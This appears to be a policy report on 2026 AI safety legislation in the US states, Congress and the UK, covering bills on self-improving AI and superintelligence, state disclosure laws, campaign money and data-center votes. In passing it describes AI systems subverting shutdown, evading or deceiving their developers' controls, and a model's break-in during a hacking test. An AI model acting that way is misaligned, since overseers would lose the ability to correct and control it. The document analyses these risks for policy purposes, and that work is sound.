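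The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar announced on September 3, would permanently ban superintelligence, which self-improving AI might produce. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. That agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", losing the right to do business.

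Common Dreams described the bill as introduced, but Sanders's office called it forthcoming, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The ban would cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands, and depending on how the full text defines that ability, it could apply to some models that companies already have. Axios also described a different objection, that talk of an AI apocalypse is a form of hype that distracts from the technology's effects on people today.

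The strongest objection to both bans is that China could overtake the United States. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counters that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use their outputs to train other models) and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

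How much this helps depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. If American companies were six months ahead and stopped completely, Chinese developers working at full speed would catch up in six months. They would need a year if they progressed at only half that speed without newer American models to copy. The reply is a good argument for a moderate slowdown, but it can't support an indefinite American ban unless China also stops or depends on the United States for nearly all its progress.

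Both bills include diplomacy and export controls to address this objection. Khanna's would also let the agency approve self-improving AI later, which would allow a response if talks fail. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence doesn't allow later approval. That makes sense if nobody could control a superintelligence, because an American one then wouldn't protect against a Chinese one.

### Proposals from the industry

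In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, assess labs and their models periodically, and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

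These conditions are poorly suited to recursive self-improvement. The main worry is that faults build up over several generations of models, each of which might look safe enough when evaluators examine it. By the time anyone could show that a disaster was imminent, people might have lost much of their ability to prevent it. The high threshold does protect companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons or on weak evidence, a danger many participants in the Maryland policy simulations took seriously.

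Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and puts the company's business interests before safety. Hashim also says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and could delay stronger legislation. Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had promoted since June. The bill would have overridden some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

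A charge of regulatory capture, like the one David Sacks made, usually means that established companies support costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Anthropic's draft does not fit that pattern very well, because it would let the government do very little to any company, including Anthropic. It better fits another kind of capture, in which an industry writes mild rules for itself to avoid stricter ones. For example, labs could pay their own evaluators. Under the draft, payment must not depend on the results, but an evaluator who reports bad results may still worry about getting the next contract.

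Bills by Schiff and Khanna contain the rules that would be hardest on small companies, such as licensing and compulsory insurance. Khanna says he did not base his bill on what AI executives wanted. The original FRONTIER Act limited the burden on small companies by reserving its stricter duties for developers that spend heavily on AI. Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and having the government pay for evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that letting companies regulate themselves has already failed with social media.

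Amodei's November essay goes further than Anthropic's draft bill. It lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit would require waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

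The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because the older model could keep working in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 75-day wait would cause a delay of about 37 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and about 12 days if it would make research only 20% faster. The rule would therefore have little effect on ordinary improvements and a larger effect on sudden leaps, when evaluators most need the time.

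Its effect on competition would depend on what "much stronger" means. If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, the wait would mostly hold back the leading company and help its rivals catch up. If the comparison is with each company's own previous model, the wait would also hold back a follower trying to close the gap, which would help the leader. The definition therefore matters to any claim of regulatory capture.

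### The proposals side by side

| Proposal and sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Definition or trigger | Agency and powers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | Introduced August 2026 | AI's ability to do AI R&D, and work it completes without human review | CAISI tracks trends, requests data and tests models | None announced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025 | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy tests models and can demand code and weights | At least $1 million a day, and no release |
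| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, with Obernolte on the original) | Original introduced July 2026, since revised | In the original, more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Commerce oversees independent evaluations and can block dangerous models | Order blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced by December 4, 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Commerce approves models after independent evaluation | No release without approval |
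| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Commerce, including CAISI, tests models, sets standards, limits growth and can block release | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties |
| Kill-switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | Public by September 2026, probably since July | AI systems that endanger people | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Shutdown |
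| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Introduced September 2026 | Organisations' use of AI agents | NIST publishes guidelines | None, as compliance is voluntary |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Announced September 2026 | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own goals or controls | New agency licenses training and deployment | Criminal penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Announced September 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can subvert shutdown, and "advanced" AI during the pause | New cabinet-level agency enforces the ban and reviews models | Up to 20 years in prison, and loss of the right to do business |
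| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress, public since October 2026 | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Commerce registers evaluators, and the government can block a model | Order blocking a model |
| Amodei's principles | Outline, November 2026 | A much stronger model about to help build the next | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, with outside testing | None specified |

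### How the proposals would treat one lab

Suppose a lab uses a new model only in-house. The model writes 80% of the code for its successor. Researchers approve each experiment before it runs, but they read little of the code.

It is unclear whether this counts as self-improvement. The model is building a different model rather than changing itself, and people still approve the experiments, but AI is doing most of the engineering for a better AI, which may then do even more of the work on the next one. Khanna's ban would probably not apply if "recursively self-improve" means improvement without human involvement. If it means any substantial contribution to a successor, the ban would cover much of what leading labs do today, including routine help with code.

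The monitoring bill is similarly ambiguous. If the lab had a testing agreement, CAISI could ask how much work AI completes without human review. The lab could honestly answer "almost none", because a person approved every experiment, or "most of the coding", because nobody read the code. CAISI would have to specify what a reviewer must do for work to count as reviewed.

The computing thresholds are clearer but may not cover the lab at all. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply if the lab started training a successor for commercial use with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not stop the existing model from writing the code, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. If better algorithms let the lab train the successor with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the successor would fall below the threshold however capable it was. The original FRONTIER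 Act would count later modifications to the successor, but the count would presumably restart if the lab trained another model from scratch. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

Under the MONITOR Act, the lab would need approval to release either model, but apparently not to use the first to build the second. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the first model before it started that work. CAISI could then decide whether approving experiments without reading the code counts as meaningful human oversight.

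That decision could matter a lot because, under Amdahl's law, the work left to people caps the overall speedup. If human approval of every experiment takes up only 2% of the original work, research could still go up to 50 times as fast. If reading the code and checking the results raised the human share to 20%, the maximum speedup would be fivefold. A requirement for human approval therefore does little to limit speed unless it also specifies how thorough the approval has to be.

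The remaining proposals would affect the lab for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop development of the successor if it counted as advanced, even if people wrote all the code. The Lieu–Moran bill would affect the lab only if something went wrong. The Stop Rogue AI Act might give the lab advice on managing its own agents, and Anthropic's draft would let the government intervene only if a disaster was imminent. Amodei's proposed wait would delay the new model's coding work by two or three months if it was much stronger than its predecessor.

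A law on self-improving AI doesn't need a perfect definition of self-improvement if it covers things an inspector can count. Companies could report how many experiments AI systems propose and run, how many hours people spend reviewing the work, and how much computing power goes to automated research. A company could manipulate any one of these figures, but making all of them misleading at once would be harder, especially with an evaluator on site.

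## Votes, enacted laws and election campaigns

States have done most of the lawmaking on AI safety. By the autumn of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, the best-known vote on AI in Congress, left states free to regulate but created no rules. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could, but hardly any named AI as the issue that decided their vote.

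### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's spending and tax bill. A state that passed AI regulations would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. AI companies had complained that state rules would hold the technology back. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors were among those who publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision on July 1, hours before it passed the bill.

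The opponents had different reasons. Governors and state legislators were defending their power to make laws, whatever they thought of AI. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. Many Democrats objected to blocking state rules while there were no federal ones.

The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for safety rules. A senator who wanted no rules for frontier models could still vote to let Tennessee protect its musicians. The total also includes senators who joined the winning side after they had lost, such as Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, who voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, later rejected Trump's claim that the danger from AI was a "hoax". Congress has still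 not passed safety rules for frontier models 17 months after the vote, although 99 senators who agreed on them would have had far more than the 60 votes most bills need to get past a Senate filibuster.

Eichen and colleagues point out that the Senate result matched public opinion, though they don't claim to know why senators voted as they did. In their April 2025 poll, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including majorities of both Democrats (66%) and Republicans (54%). They describe the parties as "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after they adjusted for ideology and other traits. But adjusting for ideology removes part of the difference between the parties, which was 12 points before adjustment, because most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats.

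### Pre-emption and the White House

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence policy bill, and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state rules on AI. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, but an executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue states and tell agencies to withhold grants. David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, said the order was needed to block "woke" rules from states run by Democrats. The White House said it would leave states' child-safety laws alone.

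Utah, a reliably Republican state, tested both statements a few months later. Its legislature was considering HB 286, which would make frontier AI companies publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) describes a one-sentence memo in which the White House told Republican lawmakers that the bill was "unfixable" and went against the administration's AI agenda. The institute, which opposes pre-emption, considers this a broken promise. The administration could reply that HB 286 covered catastrophic harm to the public as well as harm to children. But the memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that the administration was targeting "woke" rules from Democratic states.

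The institute had surveyed more than 500 Utah voters in December 2025, and 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. The institute didn't ask about HB 286, but the polling firm Public Opinion Strategies did and found 90% support. Utah voters were less hostile to the White House's general approach than the institute suggests. When they read an unattributed statement by Sacks about removing red tape so that American companies can win, 30% agreed, 29% disagreed and about 40% did neither.

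Later in 2026, pre-emption became a bargaining point in the federal safety bills, some of which would have overridden state laws.

Trump continued to resist slowing AI down, arguing that doing so would help China. His administration accepted some federal oversight, including informal testing of models, so it is best described as opposing binding limits and state rules.

### What the three state laws require

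In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Sen. Scott Wiener that would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models and let the state sue over serious safety failures. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Sen. Andrew Gounardes, was also softened before it became final. The legislature passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Gov. Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's.

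The payments news site The Paypers describes the New York and California requirements in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
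| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

The heaviest duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also requires that a model be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that large. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a frontier lab on its own. The published framework may matter more, because employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with what it promised.

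California's law covers models that a company uses only in-house. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

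None of the three laws limits automated AI R&D. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a company's unreleased model wrote most of the code for its successor, California would learn about this only if the company considered it relevant to one of those dangers. Even then, no state official could order the company to stop.

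The incident rules in California's law have a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of hacking ability and hurt nobody.

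Illinois's audits could reveal more, because auditors checking whether a company follows its framework would also see how the company uses unreleased models, if the framework covers them. The audits start in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

The laws' sponsors consider them insufficient. Five legislators from the three states published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They called their laws the three strongest of their kind "(so far)", but wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the labs to immediately set up a pacing agreement that the labs would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. They added that this would not replace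 government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond. The labs, whose promises the laws were supposed to make enforceable, had no obligation to answer the appeal.

### Bills and committees in the other states

The three frontier laws are a tiny part of what states do about AI. Lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 AI bills in 2026 by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers have had little time to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology.

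Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, sorted state AI bills by purpose. They searched about 1.45 million state bills with a two-tier keyword system, which they checked against the National Conference of State Legislatures database, and identified 3,124 that clearly concerned AI. A language model then classified each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people validated its classifications. Regulatory bills made up 61.7%, or about 1,930. Another quarter were purely procedural, meaning they would only set up a task force, a study or a report. The remaining bills, roughly 13%, would promote AI.

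Regulatory bills make up a larger share than one would expect if legislators mainly wanted to appear active. But the category doesn't separate rules by subject, so a bill on political deepfakes counts as much as one on frontier models. The classification also covers introduced bills, most of which never become law. Procedural bills can also matter. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI.

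Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up such a committee and that 18 had published reports. They scored each report's treatment of benefits and of risks in nine areas, such as health and education, from 0 (absent) to 2 (substantial). In government services, the reports received 83% of the possible points for benefits and 58% for risks. In health, the figures were about 64% and 47%. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture.

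The researchers then checked how many reports mentioned the risks in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
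| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

Of the 18 reports, 16% is three and 5% is one. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also uneven, because the repository contains documents chosen for classifying AI risks, whereas many committees set out to find uses for AI in government. Still, no committee discussed the danger at the center of the debate on self-improving AI. The reports with known dates appeared between 2020 and 2025, before that debate reached legislatures.

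Many of the recommendations were for more data, more discussion or more committees. Vermont's committee advised against any new AI-specific regulation, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep updating state law but did not say which laws.

These reports were a poor guide to frontier legislation. California and Illinois each produced one of the 18 and later passed frontier laws. In California, part of the impetus came from a separate group of frontier-model experts that Newsom had convened after his veto. That group's 2025 report is not among the 18. A few determined sponsors with expert support apparently mattered more than a general committee's view of AI.

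### Campaign money from the AI industry

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, both backed by the AI industry.

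Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go towards elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition has limited effect because funding the nonprofit's other work can free up donations for campaigns. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

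According to Sledge, Leading the Future copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A group builds a huge fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who support regulation, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. If this deters other politicians from supporting regulation, the group may never need to spend most of the fund.

Bores was the obvious target because he had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores finished second in the primary.

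The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the result was not a clear defeat for the cause. It also reveals little about whether voters wanted AI regulation, since both leading candidates supported it. The side that spent more on the race lost. Leading the Future's involvement did show that writing a frontier AI law can bring a politician a well-funded opponent, but also an ally with even more money.

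Both networks became more cautious afterwards. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future had $34 million in hand on October 26 but had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

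### Results in the contested races

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. The table shows how the AI networks did in several of the closer races, with figures from Sataua.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centers | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
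| Senate, Nebraska | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First's Republican arm | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| House, Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| House, Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

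Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but party probably explains more of them than AI policy does, since most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. In Florida, Public First spent over three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, a Republican in a good year for Democrats, still lost. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with others from the same party who ran in similar seats without either network's backing.

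Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, spending $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). These losses are poor evidence of how voters feel about AI, because about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million came from crypto, including most of the money behind the costliest defeat, in Ohio's Senate race (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

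In South Carolina, AI money became a campaign issue. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname was an attack over data centers and the people who pay for them, not over loss of control of AI.

### Data centers, jobs and AI safety

Voters could vote on data centers directly through local measures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 of these measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count of 40 out of 41. Lundry counted four land rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, as separate measures, which may account for some of the difference.

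Across Lundry's 47 measures, about 73% of some 260,000 votes favored restrictions. In Wilmington, roughly 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Support for restrictions averaged 76% on measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on the nine that did not. Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these places are not representative of the country. But national exit polls also found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

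The restrictive side's only defeat was on a measure that resembled an oversight rule. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. The measure didn't mention data centers. The result from one small city is weak evidence, but it fits Lundry's finding that voters respond most strongly when the ballot names the thing they dislike.

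Published results on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters look contradictory. CBS News reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and Reason titled a 2026 article *It was a data center election after all*. But Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% saying it drove their vote.

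Both findings can be right, because a voter can call data centers, prices and health care all major factors but give only one main reason for a vote. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues. The 1% figure probably understates concern about AI's effects, because someone worried about losing a job to AI or paying more for electricity could reasonably answer "the economy". Lundry argues that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the visible part of that issue.

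Data centers helped the Democrats' image. An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, the parties had been almost level on AI in general. However, the exit poll question covered only data centers, and the result was published by Climate Power, a climate advocacy group. It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, nevertheless credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races.

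No published exit poll appears to have asked about loss of control, superintelligence or AI that builds its own successors. The closest evidence is Cygnal's question about which industries Democrats should crack down on, where AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. The wording implies that some industry deserves a crackdown, and people could have chosen AI companies because of jobs, prices, privacy or safety. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Mills quotes him as saying they felt the world was "less and less in their control".

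Opposition to data centers could slow AI development whatever its motive, because frontier labs need enormous amounts of computing power. But a town that blocks a data center has no say over what a lab does with the computers it already has, and the developer may build elsewhere. Local bans are therefore a poor substitute for a safety law, even for people who want AI to advance more slowly.

### Why states passed laws and Congress did not

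In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that voters in toss-up House districts favored guardrails as strongly as voters in states with competitive Senate races. Such preferences are long-standing, but Congress has not acted on them. The usual explanation is low salience, meaning that almost nobody bases their vote on the issue, so members risk little by ignoring public opinion.

Salience can't be the whole explanation, because AI was hardly a top issue for voters in California, New York or Illinois either. Fewer people can block a bill in those states than in Washington. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three when the laws passed, so a sponsor had to persuade one party and one governor. In Congress, a safety bill needs the support of a committee chair, the leaders of both chambers and usually 60 senators, plus the signature of a president who opposes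 binding limits. The Utah memo suggests that the president's opposition discourages state Republicans too.

Governors also shaped the laws. Newsom rejected shutdown requirements and accepted disclosure, and Hochul moved New York's law in the same direction. Disclosure is a small burden for large developers, several of which already published safety frameworks, and it gives opponents fewer reasons to fight. Popular support for "safety standards" can be enough to get a disclosure law through a legislature. It is little help to a sponsor seeking licences or limits on research, because companies have firm views on those measures and voters do not.

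Pre-emption makes a federal deal harder. Companies would gain most from a national law if it replaced the state laws, so they have a reason to ask for that in return for accepting federal rules. Supporters of the state laws would want strong federal standards in exchange for giving up those laws, and such standards may be too strong for Republican leaders. Both sides can also accept having no deal, since supporters would keep the state laws and the other side would avoid federal regulation.

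Campaign money probably made a smaller difference. Leading the Future's effort to make an example of Bores also attracted $15 million to his side, and the group largely avoided close races afterwards. The threat of such spending may still have discouraged some members from sponsoring bills, an effect that would not appear in election results.

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor. Many of them promised action on AI during the campaign. Most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

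## Governments, parliaments and the public outside the United States

People in several other countries worry about AI as much as Americans do, but public worry does not reliably predict which governments have made binding rules. The European Union has placed legal duties on developers of the most powerful models. The United Kingdom has not, although its politicians have repeatedly debated superintelligence and its governing party promised a law in 2024. China regulates public AI services closely, yet its people appear to be among the most optimistic about the technology.

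### Britain's campaign for a law on superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its staff brief members one at a time about the risk of extinction, then ask them to publicly support binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the group's own count of 125 signatories on May 5, 2026, about 9% of the roughly 1,450 MPs and members of the House of Lords. About the same share of the US House signed one or both of the 2026 letters on AI.

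ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls superintelligence a danger to national and global security and asks the government to deliver the binding rules it promised. It does not ask for a ban, although ControlAI wants one. A signature is therefore evidence of support for regulation and of some concern about superintelligence, but not of support for a ban.

In a House of Lords exchange on January 26, 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, one member argued that rules would have to be global because AI research can take place almost anywhere. Three days later Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the House that nobody knows how to contain AI smarter than people. He supported banning its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public accepts it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

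The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 8, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. MPs have to book slots for introducing such bills in advance, so the bill was not a reaction to the resignation. It would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems in the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on September 11 to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

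Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government help, so this one resembles the American bills that sponsors file to make their position public. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the case for the bill rested on national sovereignty and the phrase "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. Politicians in Washington, by contrast, more often cite national strength as a reason to build advanced AI first.

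Other MPs have tried smaller steps. More than ten backed an amendment that would let ministers order British data centers to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI, which advised on it. On November 19, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru was due to lead a debate calling for binding rules and limits on runaway AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. However, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a very similar debate for October 26, so either that debate was postponed or the November one was not the first.

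Published polls of MPs do not appear to cover AI that builds its own successors, so signatures and speeches are the best evidence of what MPs think. Some of that evidence traces back to a single organisation, ControlAI, which also has a campaign in Canada. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that MPs and senators in that campaign call for an international ban with verification. Similar wording in two parliaments is therefore not a sign that legislators reached the same view independently.

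### What the British government has and has not done

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, found in October 2026 that the UK government had not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

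*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed at Labour's autumn conference that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said it lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

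John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. British copyright law is also hard to apply to training done abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law is also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, since a model trained entirely on licensed data could be just as dangerous.

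Narayan's point about infrastructure is harder to dismiss. If nobody in Britain can build superintelligence, banning it there would prevent very little, and the same objection applies to Sobel's bill. Supporters' best answer is that a government that has already bound itself is more credible when it asks others to do the same. Their letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

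Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in a letter on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee opened an inquiry the next month. It first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

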